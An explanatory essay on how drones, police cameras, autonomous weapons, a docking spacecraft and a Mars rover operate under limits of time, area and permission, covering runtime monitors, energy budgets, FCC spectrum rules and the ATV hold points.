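Geocaging keeps a drone inside a set boundary. The broader term "geofencing" also covers zones that a drone must stay out of. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* describes the European standard EN 4709-005, under which the pilot uploads the horizontal and vertical limits before take-off. The system must reject waypoints and automatic commands outside the flight geography. It gives a caution if the drone leaves the flight geography, and a warning if it leaves the operational volume, which triggers contingency or termination measures.

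Rejecting bad waypoints is not enough, because wind or a software fault can still carry the drone across the boundary. Runtime assurance adds a simple monitor that checks the main controller during flight. ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for this approach in aircraft. It works as follows:

1. The main controller, which may be complex or include machine learning, proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses the drone's position and speed to calculate whether the drone could still stop inside its boundary after following that command until the next check.
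3. If it could, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor gives control to a backup controller, which brakes and hovers.
5. The main controller regains control only once the drone is well inside the boundary. Without this extra distance, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup controller to show that the drone stays within the boundary. They still have to test the main controller, because a drone that keeps switching to the backup cannot complete its deliveries.

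The switching condition in step 2 must trigger early enough for the backup controller to stop the drone before it leaves the contingency volume. Suppose the delivery drone flies at 15 m/s and the monitor checks it ten times a second. The drone needs 45 m to react and stop, plus 7 m for position errors and 1.5 m for the distance it covers between checks. The monitor therefore has to intervene at least 53.5 m before the outer edge of the volume.

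This figure assumes a steady speed. If the main controller could make the drone accelerate between checks, the monitor would have to add an allowance like the one Platzer and Quesel calculated for trains.

Staged grants complicate geocaging because the pilot uploads the cage before take-off. One solution is to use an outer boundary that encloses the whole route and triggers termination, and an inner boundary that moves forward with each grant and triggers a hover. The railway yard lies inside the outer boundary, so the operator can't use evidence for that boundary to show that the drone will stop at the yard, and needs to test the inner boundary separately.

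### Changing individual commands

A monitor can also correct individual commands while leaving the main controller in charge. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) developed software that can block, delay or insert commands. They tested it on a simulated adaptive cruise control for a car, but the method could also work for a drone approaching a boundary.

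The safety rule is a hybrid automaton, a model that combines separate modes, such as accelerating and braking, with equations for continuous motion. Each mode has conditions for entering and staying in it. Software called an enforcer calculates when the car will break a condition and acts at that moment, even between two regular checks.

In the test case, the car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind another car that travels at a constant 13.9 m/s. The gap must stay above 10 m. A faulty controller keeps ordering acceleration, and without the enforcer the gap falls below the limit. With the enforcer, the run goes as follows:

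| Time | Command from the controller | Action by the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap is large enough |
| 5.22 s | None | Inserts a command to hold speed, because the gap has fallen below 100 m |
| 9 s | Accelerate | Blocks the command, because the gap is only 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts a command to slow down |

The controller sends one command per second. A system that could act only at those moments would have had to correct the car too early, at 5 s, or too late, at 6 s, instead of at 5.22 s.

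Sarwar and colleagues calculate a car's highest safe speed as √(v_f² + 2b(d − 10)), where d is the gap in metres to the car in front, v_f is that car's speed and b is the braking deceleration. The edge of a drone's corridor does not move, so v_f is zero and the formula becomes Platzer and Quesel's condition for trains, with an added 10 m margin.

The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to a command, during which the delivery drone would travel 7 cm. But a safety monitor has to meet its deadline every time, and an average does not show how long the slowest response takes. The result also comes from one simulated sequence of commands.

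The method works only if every permitted state offers at least one action that leads to another permitted state. A multirotor can usually brake and hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone can't turn around within the 100 m corridor. Near the end of the corridor, no command could keep it inside, so the planner has to prevent it from getting that close to the end.

### Wrong position and height data

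A monitor can enforce a boundary only as accurately as it can locate the drone. If the satellite receiver places the delivery drone 40 m west of its true position, the autopilot will steer the reported position onto the centre line, and the drone will fly 40 m east of it. A monitor that uses the same receiver will not detect the error, and neither will a controller that relies on the drone's position reports.

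The contingency margin does not cover such an error, because it allows only 3 m for satellite navigation. A second receiver helps if the first one is faulty, but jamming or false satellite signals can affect both. The CAA's containment rules therefore require the operator to consider outside hazards that could invalidate a claim of independence, such as electromagnetic interference, lightning and ice.

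A lost positioning signal is easier to handle than a false one because the drone can detect the loss and start a planned descent. It can detect a plausible false position only by comparing it with another source, such as a camera or radar.

FOCA also lists compass, autopilot, motor and remote-control failures, loss of the radio link and human error as causes of a fly-away. A compass fault is a particular problem for a backup controller because, if the drone's heading estimate is wrong, it can tilt the wrong way when trying to brake and accelerate towards the boundary instead.

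Height is also difficult because people measure it from different starting points. EN 4709-005 allows limits above sea level, above the ground or above the take-off point. If the depot is 20 m higher than the canal, a drone that takes off from the depot and flies 60 m above that point is 80 m above the canal. It would break a limit of 60 m above ground even though its sensor and software were working correctly.

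Barometric height readings also drift with the weather. Near sea level, a pressure change of 1 hPa corresponds to about 8 m of height. If the pressure rises by 2 hPa during a long flight, the sensor reads about 16 m too low, and a drone that holds an indicated 60 m is actually at about 76 m. That uses up nearly all of the 17.5 m margin calculated above. FOCA's allowance of 1 m for barometric error therefore suits short flights better than long ones, unless the drone corrects for pressure changes.

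### Battery reserves at a gate

A drone that needs permission to continue partway through a mission must have a place to wait, a way back and enough energy for both. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a planned delivery to Hohe See, a wind farm in the German part of the North Sea. The drone must get the wind farm operator's permission before it crosses the boundary, and must choose one of the available routes inside. If the turbine is not ready to receive it, the drone flies laps while it waits. If something goes wrong, it returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea.

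A complete grant for this flight would also need an expiry time and a rule for revoking it. For example, permission to approach the turbine could expire when the maintenance crew's time slot ends, and the wind farm operator could revoke it at any time before the final descent.

The last resort depends on the location. In the same paper, a drone carrying humanitarian aid can't crash on purpose, because no safe crash site is known and the aircraft may be needed for later deliveries. A cargo drone flying between regional airports can divert to a third airport if rescue helicopters block its route.

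Suppose the delivery drone starts with 400 Wh and uses 20 Wh per minute, whether it hovers or flies forward. Take-off, the delivery itself and the final landing use 20 Wh each, and the operator keeps 40 Wh in reserve. Each 1,500 m segment takes 100 seconds and uses 33 Wh. The table gives the energy at each gate if the drone has not had to wait.

| Gate | Energy on arrival | Needed to return to the depot | Needed to deliver and then return |
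|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 347 Wh | 93 Wh | 313 Wh |
| 3,000 m | 313 Wh | 127 Wh | 280 Wh |
| 4,500 m | 280 Wh | 160 Wh | 247 Wh |

The drone can easily return from any gate, but it has only 33 Wh to spare if it is to complete the delivery. That allows 100 seconds of waiting in total across all gates. If it hovers for the full two minutes at the first gate, it has 307 Wh left but needs 313 Wh to deliver and return, so it can't use a grant that arrives at the end of the wait. The drone should turn back once it has waited 100 seconds, because it can no longer finish the mission after that.

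A second landing site can allow more waiting time than a slightly larger battery. If the drone can land 750 m from the customer, the flight after delivery uses 17 Wh instead of 133 Wh. This raises the spare energy to 150 Wh, enough for a two-minute wait at each of the three gates. After those waits, the drone would have 160 Wh left at the third gate, exactly what it needs to return to the depot with its reserve intact.

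Wind can remove that balance. A 5 m/s headwind on the way back reduces the drone's ground speed to 10 m/s, and a return from the third gate then needs 210 Wh. The planner should therefore calculate the energy for the retreat using the forecast wind, and the drone should repeat the calculation with the measured wind before it leaves each gate.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that drones should make more decisions of this kind on board, because a remote operator may have poor information about the situation or an unreliable link. In staged missions, the drone can choose freely among the routes and landing sites that its grant already covers. A route outside the grant still needs the controller's approval, so the operator should get likely diversions approved before take-off.

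### Whether manufacturers should enforce limits

In January 2025, the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI reportedly replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. Pilots previously had to unlock such a zone before flying there, so DJI in effect acted as a controller, and the unlocking served as the confirmation. Pilots now receive a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly.

The argument for a lock is that many pilots break limits by mistake. A pilot may not know the rules, may misread a map or may dismiss a warning without reading it, and a lock stops the flight in all three cases. It also protects people who have no say in the pilot's decision, such as passengers on an approaching aircraft. A lock is still useful against mistakes even though a determined offender could modify the software or use another drone.

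The argument against manufacturer-imposed flight locks is that the aviation authority, not the manufacturer, grants permission to fly. A lock based on the manufacturer's map can block an authorised flight, such as a runway inspection or a search for a missing person, while the pilot waits for the drone to be unlocked. The map can also miss a restriction that the authority imposed an hour ago, and a pilot may then assume the flight is permitted because the drone isn't locked. Under EASA's guidance, the operator is responsible for operating the drone safely, which supports leaving the final decision to the operator.

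The choice between a lock and a warning depends on how much harm each kind of error could do. Near a runway, one wrongly permitted flight could do far more harm than many delayed inspections, so a lock is reasonable if the pilot can remove it quickly by presenting the authority's permission. A warning is easier to defend around less dangerous sites where restrictions change often. Geocaging avoids much of the dispute because the drone relies on limits the operator enters, as approved for that flight, instead of the manufacturer's map.

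### The safety argument

An operator applying under the SORA must submit a safety case, which EASA calls a comprehensive safety portfolio. It links each claim to the requirements that follow from it and to evidence that the operator has met them. EASA rates each precaution by how much it reduces the risk and by how certain that reduction is, and the lower rating counts. A good termination system backed by weak evidence therefore gets a low rating.

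Limited grants can support several claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken grant endangers only people along the current stage | Calculated margins, population data, tests that the drone stops at each gate | Software that treats the whole route as released |
| A drone without a renewal waits and then returns | Flight tests with the link cut, an energy budget that includes wind | An occupied return corridor |
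| A drone that leaves its operational volume comes down in the buffer | Failure analysis, proof of independence, termination tests | A power supply or position source shared with the autopilot |
| The confirmation detects a danger ahead | Trials with known hazards, including how many the check missed | Old or incomplete data |

A few successful demonstrations prove little about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback fails in fewer than 1% of cases, an operator needs about 300 independent trials with no failures. Engineers can run many of these in simulation, but the CAA requires them to justify why the simulated conditions are valid.

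Staged grants limit how far the drone can travel on a mistaken permission, but they do not make its motors or autopilot more reliable. Three two-minute waits for confirmation also extend the 400-second outbound flight to 760 seconds, which nearly doubles the time in which a part can fail over the town. A gate is therefore worth adding only if its confirmation removes more risk than the extra flight time creates.

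A drone with the correct permission can also behave unsafely inside its boundary. Under the SORA, an operation can go out of control while the drone is within its operational volume, for instance if it crashes on its approved route. The SORA therefore has separate requirements for avoiding crewed aircraft, training the crew, maintaining the drone and flying in bad weather. EASA leaves the risk of collision between two drones to a future version, and the SORA does not cover privacy or security.

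The drone could lower its parcel onto a child in the customer's garden without leaving its volume, exceeding its speed limit or using an expired grant. Evidence that it stays within its boundary doesn't show that it would avoid this accident. The operator would need tests of how reliably the drone detects people below it on an open lawn, in poor light and under trees.

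## Time-limited permission to use radio links, cameras and weapons

Permission to fly over a place does not include permission to transmit, film or use force there. The delivery drone may have an approved volume above the railway yard but no right to use a particular radio frequency or record the people working below. Different bodies usually decide these matters. In the United States, the FAA authorises flights and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may transmit. Within the limits of the law, a police department sets many of the rules on what its own drones may film.

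Permission to use equipment can end at a different time from permission to move. A police drone may have no reason to film once officers arrive, but it still has to fly back and needs its control link until it lands. The signed missions proposed for some robots can forbid the use of a sensor for the whole journey if the task does not need it.

### Frequencies for one flight

Most American drones receive their commands on unlicensed frequencies, which Wi-Fi routers also use. Other users may interfere with them there, as the FCC's *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2026) acknowledges. In August 2024, the FCC adopted rules for a protected alternative in the band from 5030 to 5091 MHz. Under the FCC's *Spectrum Rules and Policies for the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), the controller will be an automated "dynamic frequency management system". An operator will use it as follows:

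1. The operator registers and requests frequencies for a single flight, limited to the area and time that the flight needs. The operator also certifies that the FAA has authorised the flight and that the pilots have any licences they need.
2. The system checks that the radios are certified models and looks for frequencies that are free in that area at that time.
3. If it finds some, it assigns them to the operator exclusively for the flight. It may also limit the transmitting power.
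4. The ground station confirms that its own radio and the drone's are programmed to keep to the assigned frequencies.
5. The ground station reports when the drone takes off and when it lands.

An assignment may last no more than 24 hours and must normally begin within seven days of the request. The FCC set both limits to stop operators from hoarding frequencies. Requests are first come, first served. A flight in the National Radio Quiet Zone, which protects radio telescopes in and around West Virginia, can take much longer to arrange because the system normally has to allow 20 days for objections.

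The frequency assignment covers only messages that support the safety or regularity of the flight. A police drone's video of a burglary is "payload" and has to be sent on another frequency.

Once the drone is in the air, the system may not end or change its frequency assignment unless the operator asks. In an emergency, the system should put requests from public safety bodies first, but it can't take a frequency from a drone in flight to satisfy them. Under European airspace rules, by contrast, a provider may withdraw an ordinary flight's authorisation to make room for a rescue flight. The stricter protection for radio makes sense because a drone that has just lost its airspace may have to fly home by another route, and the operator then needs the control link more than before.

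The assignment must also cover the entire flight, so the system can't assign the delivery drone a channel as far as the railway yard and assign one for the rest of the route later. But it must be able to process requests for changes during the flight. The FCC was thinking of emergency services, which often can't predict how long they will need a drone.

### When an assignment runs out in the air

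A drone that loses its control link carries out its stored fallback, but the operator can no longer steer it away from a helicopter or tell it that the landing site is occupied. The operator also can't revoke its permission to move or film.

A drone can lose its radio link when its frequency assignment expires, just as it can from interference. Operators may transmit in the band only under an assignment, and the rules set no grace period for a late flight. An operator can request more time, but the system can grant it only if the frequency is free. If another operator has the channel from 14:17, a drone still flying at 14:18 must stop transmitting or risk disrupting the other drone's control link.

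An operator can use the drone's battery life to choose a safe end time. The delivery drone's planned round trip takes 16 minutes 20 seconds, including take-off, delivery and landing. If it leaves at 14:00, an assignment until 14:17 covers the plan. But if it uses the 100 seconds of waiting time that its battery allows, it lands at 14:18, after the assignment has ended. A full battery lasts 20 minutes, so an assignment until 14:20 can't run out before the battery does. If take-off could be delayed by five minutes, the operator should ask for 14:25.

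The disadvantage is that the channel may sit idle for several minutes after the drone lands. The landing report lets the system release the channel early.

A link on a protected frequency can still fail if a building blocks the signal or a jammer transmits on the same frequency. The first rules cover direct links within radio line of sight, although an operator may place several ground stations along a route. In long periods of congestion, flights that use a single station should have priority, which could disadvantage a drone that needs several stations for a 6 km route through a town.

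### An unfinished system

Some of the technical rules took effect on 7 February 2025. The FCC delayed the sections on requests, management systems and certified radios until the Office of Management and Budget had reviewed the information they require people to submit.

The delay also applied to an interim procedure meant for use until the first management system starts work. Under this procedure, an operator first gets the FAA's agreement to use part of the band, then registers the flight with the FCC online. The interim procedure opens 20 MHz, but the management system will later have only 10 MHz to assign.

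All interim assignments end as soon as the first management system begins operating. Read literally, this rule would take away the frequency of any drone flying on an interim assignment at that moment, which a management system is never allowed to do. The FCC can avoid this problem by setting the start date late enough for most interim assignments to have expired.

In April 2026, the FCC described implementation as ongoing and asked how to speed it up. *FCC Seeks to Expand Deployment of US Made Drones and Dedicated Spectrum*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, said more plainly that the FCC had not yet taken the steps needed to put the band into use.

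The FCC has since opened other bands to drones. In October 2026, it removed a restriction that had kept them out of 50 MHz of licensed mobile phone spectrum around 800 MHz, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026). In November, it opened the 450 MHz aviation band, which had carried only voice calls, to flight-control data. AIN's *FCC Opens 450-MHz Band to Drone and eVTOL Data Links* (2026) explains that only Aura Network Systems qualifies for the nationwide licence, because it already holds the licences for all 54 ground stations.

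Under a nationwide licence, the permission belongs to the network and does not expire with each flight, so there is no danger of an assignment running out in the air. Aura can still lose the licence. Under the draft order that AIN describes, it must meet coverage targets after four and eight years, and it loses the licence automatically if it misses the second set. It may choose to meet the targets at 5,000 feet, where it expects more demand, instead of at 400 feet. The delivery drone flies at about 200 feet, so it could lack coverage even if Aura meets every target.

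### Cameras on police drones

Some American police departments send a drone to an emergency call before officers arrive. To avoid filming homes and gardens on the route, they tell the pilot to keep the camera raised to the horizon until the drone reaches the scene. The pilot may lower the camera there and should raise it again for the flight back.

A camera pointed at the horizon still sees the ground ahead. If its picture spans 50 degrees from top to bottom, the lower edge points 25 degrees down, so from a height of 60 m the camera films the ground from about 130 m ahead and beyond. Zooming in to a span of 5 degrees moves the nearest visible ground to about 1.4 km away, but makes people there appear roughly ten times larger. A rule about the camera's angle therefore also needs limits on zoom and recording.

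The police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. Their policy forbids pilots from intentionally recording places where people can reasonably expect privacy, such as a home or yard, unless they have a warrant or there is an emergency. It suggests turning the camera off or away as a precaution. The department says its drones respond to calls and do not patrol.

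*The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (Mehrotra and Marx, WIRED, 2024) compared records of nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights with emergency calls. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose and matched no relevant call. Poor record-keeping could explain some of these flights, but it also prevents anyone outside the department from confirming the claim about patrols.

Flight paths are even less useful for checking the privacy rule, because they show where a drone was and not where its camera pointed. An auditor would need the video, or a log of the camera's angle, zoom and recording status. Chula Vista refused a journalist's request for a month of drone video, but in 2023 a California appeals court ruled that the city could not treat all such videos as exempt from disclosure.

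All of these restrictions are rules for staff. A pilot can break them by mistake or on purpose, and the department finds out only if someone checks. A software lock would keep the camera raised until the drone came within, say, 150 m of the reported address, which is the last 5% of a 3 km flight. Permission to lower it could lapse after 20 minutes unless a supervisor renewed it.

A lock can keep the camera off when the pilot needs it, because the caller may have given the wrong address or an injured person may have walked away from the right one. The pilot therefore needs an override, and the software should record who used it and why. A lock also doesn't limit where the camera points once the drone has arrived, so it would not stop someone from filming a neighbour's window.

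Such limits matter for privacy because most people under the route have nothing to do with the call. They can't easily tell whether a drone is filming them, and they have no chance to object. Storing the video adds to the problem. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme whose aircraft photographed most of the city during the day, because the police could use the stored pictures to trace people's movements over time. One drone crossing a neighbourhood is far less intrusive, but stored video from thousands of flights over the same streets comes closer to what concerned the court.

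Leaving some cameras on can also make flights safer. Many drones use small cameras to avoid obstacles, to hold their position when satellite navigation fails and to check the ground before landing. The pilot may also rely on the forward camera to spot a helicopter. Switching off all cameras over private gardens would protect privacy but make a crash there more likely.

The two aims conflict less if the grant has separate permissions for viewing, transmitting and recording. The navigation software can then use each picture for a fraction of a second and delete it, and the pilot can watch the forward view without storing it. This works best if the navigation cameras have no connection to the recorder. Otherwise, a later software update could remove the separation without anyone outside the department noticing.

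### Weapons with limits of time and area

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon system must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The original 2012 version limited only the time.

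Like the permissions given to drones and trains, this one has a limit, after which the weapon needs further approval to continue. The directive leaves the people who use the weapon to set the limits in minutes and kilometres. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off, but it does not require a person to approve each target.

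The weapon can obtain further input only if the operator can answer, so it must be able to end the engagement by itself if the link fails. The 2012 version included a related rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If such a weapon lost communications, it was allowed to select and engage only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen.

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to adopt binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It recommended prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. It also called for supervision by people who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in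 time.

The ICRC argues that someone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful without choosing the exact target, time or place of each strike, and that this judgment becomes less reliable as the situation changes. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of an area once an hour on average. A weapon active over 1 km² for ten minutes would encounter one about one time in six. Over 10 km² and six hours, it would encounter about 60. The number of encounters depends on both area and duration, so limiting only one would not cap it.

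The United States has long argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons and that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, for example through munitions that deactivate themselves. Time limits also suit some uses poorly. A ship's missile defence may have to stay ready for weeks, and the crew would be in danger if its permission lapsed during an attack. A system that operates for a long time over open sea may also endanger fewer civilians than one that operates for ten minutes in a town.

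These are good arguments against one fixed time limit for every weapon, but the ICRC did not propose one. It recommended a combination of limits, so a defensive system could operate for a long time if its targets and surroundings were restricted enough. The deeper disagreement is about who sets the limits. Under the directive, the department sets its own policy and can change it, while the ICRC wants obligations that a government can't revise alone. Human Rights Watch has criticised the directive on similar grounds.

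States have already accepted binding time limits for one kind of weapon, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Under a 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand of the original number still works as a mine after 120 days. The limits do not rely on anyone sending a signal, and they allow for a measurable rate of failure.

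### Which permission should end first

Letting a permission expire is safest when the equipment can stop without affecting the vehicle. A drone that stops recording flies as before, so permission to record can be short and can end without warning. The table shows how stopping other equipment would affect the vehicle.

| Equipment | What is lost when it stops | When permission should end |
|---|---|---|
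| Camera recording | Evidence or a record of the scene | As soon as the task is complete |
| Live forward video | Possibly the pilot's only view of other aircraft | After landing, unless another sensor can replace it |
| Obstacle sensors | The ability to avoid a collision | After landing |
| Control link | Steering, renewals and revocation | After the longest possible flight |
| Weapon | The ability to attack, and any protection it gives | At a set time, with further use requiring operator input |

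Permission to use the control link should expire last. If a delivery drone's movement grant and radio permission both end when it reaches a railway yard, the operator loses contact just when the drone needs instructions. Mars rovers can work without a continuous link because they can stand still until the next scheduled radio contact, but a hovering drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

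## Spacecraft docking and Mars rovers

A cargo spacecraft near a space station is in almost constant radio contact, so its controllers can place gates minutes apart. A Mars rover may wait a day or more for new instructions. It therefore receives permission for a day's work at a time, or sometimes three days' work, and has to make many of the checks on board.

### Hold points on the way to the Space Station

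The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was an uncrewed cargo ship of about 20 tonnes. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent five to the International Space Station. The first, Jules Verne, docked on 3 April 2008. Its controllers in Toulouse worked with the mission control centres in Moscow and Houston.

De Pasquale reports in *Atv Jules Verne* that the craft steered itself from a point 39 km behind and 5 km below the station. Like a train's movement authority, each grant ended at a set place. The craft could fly to the next hold point, where it kept its position until controllers in Toulouse sent a "GO" command. ESA's *Shooting a Par-3 hole in space* (2008) places the last four hold points 3,500 m, 249 m, 19 m and 11 m from the docking port.

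The table shows the last three points, with the waiting times from ESA's timetable for the docking, which the news site Spaceflight Now published.

| Hold point | Distance from the port | Planned wait | What happened before the next GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 249 m | 37 minutes | The craft switched on its laser sensors, and Toulouse checked that it was inside the approach corridor |
| S4 | 19 m | 15 minutes | The craft turned to line up with the port, and Toulouse checked it again |
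| S41 | 11 m | 5 minutes | Toulouse made a last check, and the crew and Moscow gave their approval |

The two outer points lie close to where the navigation method changes. Beyond 250 m, the ATV compared satellite navigation signals received on both spacecraft. Inside 250 m, reflections from the station can distort those signals, so the craft used lasers and reflectors instead. From 20 m, it also followed the port's small swaying movements. At each point, controllers could therefore check a new sensor or a new kind of steering before the craft depended on it.

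At S3, the flight rules required an approach angle within a 7.5-degree corridor, which allowed an offset of about 33 m from the docking axis. In a rehearsal on 31 March, the angle never exceeded 0.5 degrees, or about 2 m at that distance.

One laser instrument guided the craft, and a second, working at a different wavelength, sent data to a separate onboard monitor. The crew had a video picture and a Russian radar. A fault in the steering sensor would therefore not have given the monitor and the crew false readings as well, as a fault in a shared satellite receiver can on a drone.

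Waiting also let the controllers time the craft's departure from S3 for daylight. In ESA's timetable for the fifth ATV, the station passed into darkness three minutes after the craft reached S3, and the craft left less than two minutes after sunrise. Daylight probably justified the wait, because the crew had no window facing the ATV and relied on the camera.

### Orders to hold, retreat or leave

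ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands the crew could use to interrupt an approach. HOLD stopped the craft, RETREAT sent it back and ESCAPE sent it away from the station. ABORT also sent it away, but through separate software and hardware, in case the main computers had failed. The flight director in Toulouse could stop the approach even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong.

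The craft could also leave without an order. ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS* (2006) describes a funnel-shaped safety corridor that narrowed towards the port. Abnormal behaviour in the corridor would trigger an automatic collision avoidance manoeuvre. ESA's *Jules Verne* adds that a safety unit independent of the normal guidance system controlled this manoeuvre.

Who acted first depended on the ATV's distance from the station. If something failed more than 20 m out, the astronauts were mainly to report it, because ground controllers had more data and enough time to act. Closer in, the astronauts could send the ESCAPE command themselves if the ATV left its corridor or its safety system had a problem. At the final speed of 7 cm/s, the ATV would cover 20 m in just under five minutes and the last 11 m in about two and a half.

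Revocation works better here than on a railway because the craft moves so slowly. Each of the ATV's small thrusters produces 220 N, and a braking force of that size would stop the 20-tonne craft from 7 cm/s within about 22 cm. The controllers also had no second vehicle waiting to use the space, so they did not need the craft to acknowledge the order quickly.

The teams decided in advance which command to use. Beskow, who worked on all five ATV missions, says the operations team discussed possible failures at length and recorded its decisions in a reference document.

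### If the engines stop

A spacecraft approaching a station can lose the ability to brake. Di Sotto, Bastante and Drai explain that engineers usually protect against this by designing each part of the approach so that, if thrust stops at any point, the drifting craft stays clear of the station for a certain time.

Orbital motion makes this possible. A craft directly behind the station that moves forward also climbs into a slightly higher, slower orbit, and so begins to fall behind. At the station's height in 2008, about 337 km, the standard equations of relative motion give the furthest it can advance before it falls back:

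greatest advance ≈ 416 s × closing speed

The timetable allowed the ATV 21 minutes to travel the 230 m from S3 to S4, an average of 0.18 m/s. If it had lost all thrust at that speed soon after leaving S3, it would have come about 76 m closer to the station and then dropped back. One orbit later, it would have been about 3 km further from the station than when it lost thrust.

The protection ends near the port. At 7 cm/s a disabled craft can still advance 29 m, but S4 is only 19 m away, so a craft that fails beyond S4 could drift into the station. Every slow, straight approach has this problem because the craft must eventually touch the port. For the last stretch, safety depended on working thrusters and a second way to command them. This makes S4 a natural place for a thorough check, since it is the last hold point before the final few metres.

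### The approach that stopped at 11 m

ESA required the ATV to demonstrate each function before a safety-critical stage relied on it. The ATV Jules Verne performed the collision avoidance manoeuvre on 14 March 2008, far from the station. On 29 March it flew to a point 3,500 m from the station, then left with an ESCAPE manoeuvre.

On 31 March, the Jules Verne ATV carried out RETREAT, HOLD and RESUME commands about 150 m from the station. It then continued to 11 m and stopped, although it could physically have docked. *Jules Verne ATV given 'go' for docking* (2008) reports that the craft also withdrew correctly when the astronauts sent ESCAPE. The station's managers reviewed the results and approved the docking on 2 April, the day before it took place.

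The stop provided measurements from almost the whole approach without risking contact. At 12 m, the craft was already within the mechanical limits for docking. It was closing at less than 7 cm/s, less than 10 cm off to one side and tilted by less than 1 degree.

The team still had to infer how the ATV would behave over the last 11 m. De Pasquale explains that the craft used the same control modes from S4 to contact, so the team assumed that if it flew correctly from 19 m to 11 m, it would continue to do so. Three days later, it flew correctly all the way to contact. The rehearsal showed that the abort commands worked, but because it followed a plan and the craft had no fault, it gave little evidence of how reliably the controllers would have noticed a real failure.

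### A plan for a Martian day

The Perseverance rover has explored Mars since February 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California send it a plan for one or more Martian days (sols). A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes each way (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*).

The signal time is only a small part of the delay. On its record day, Perseverance covered 411.7 m in about 4 hours 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that speed, it would drive 75 m during the longest round trip of a signal. But engineers also need time to study the new pictures and write commands. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, put the average planning shift at 6.5 hours. During the two delays combined, the rover would drive about 680 m at the same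 speed, further than it has ever gone in one sol. If it requested its next grant while driving, it would therefore have to stop before the answer arrived.

Before October 2023, the plan fixed the time of every activity. Operators allowed generous margins because they couldn't predict how long a motor would take to warm up or a drive to finish. When a drive ended early, the rover stayed idle until the next activity was due. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover in which activities used on average 28% less than their allotted resources.

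Software called On Board Planner now adjusts the timetable on Mars. The plan contains limits, and the rover makes choices within them.

| | Set by the engineers | Chosen on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Waypoints, the goal of the drive and forbidden areas | The path around rocks and steep slopes |
| Time | Earliest start, latest start and a cutoff | The start time within that window |
| Energy | Lowest battery charge and highest power use | When to sleep, wake and heat equipment |
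| Order | What must come first and what may not overlap | Whether to move an activity earlier or later |
| Extra work | A list of optional activities | Which of them to do with the energy and time left |

In an example from JPL (2025), the drive must follow the morning's science observations and may not overlap a radio pass, when an orbiter overhead relays data. The rover must also stay within physical limits while driving. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, gives a maximum tilt of 24 degrees and a clearance of 20 cm under the rover's belly.

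The scheduling method is simple because the rover's main computer is slow. The software takes activities in order of priority, puts each in the first slot that satisfies all the limits and never rearranges them. If an activity can't begin on time, for instance because a motor is still cold, the software delays it. If the delay becomes too long, the software cancels that start and looks for another slot within the permitted window. An activity that misses its slot can therefore run later only if the engineers' original limits still allow it.

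By late 2024, Moffi and colleagues had counted nearly 800 m of additional driving due to the software, with up to 75 m in a single drive. When two attempts to collect a rock sample failed, the software switched the rover off early each time and saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports an overall increase in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

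Engineers on Earth have little chance to revoke this authority, because a drive is usually over by the time they see that it is going badly. The rover therefore has to detect the problem itself, stop, and stay still until the next instructions arrive.

### Forbidden areas that grow

Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map from camera pictures and steers around large rocks and steep slopes. It does not recognise hazards such as soft sand. According to NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*, engineers therefore mark such places as "keep-out zones" on the rover's map.

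The rover estimates its position by comparing pictures as it moves, and small errors add up. The software tracks the possible error and enlarges every keep-out zone by that distance. Suppose a corridor between two fields of sand is 60 m wide. With a possible error of 10 m, the rover may use only the middle 40 m. If the possible error reaches 30 m, the rover can no longer use the corridor.

The rover's grant therefore shrinks gradually as its information gets older, starting with the places where a position error would be most dangerous. A lease, by contrast, gives its holder the same permission until it expires. A designer could apply the rover's rule to a drone that loses satellite navigation, as long as the drone has somewhere to land before its corridor closes.

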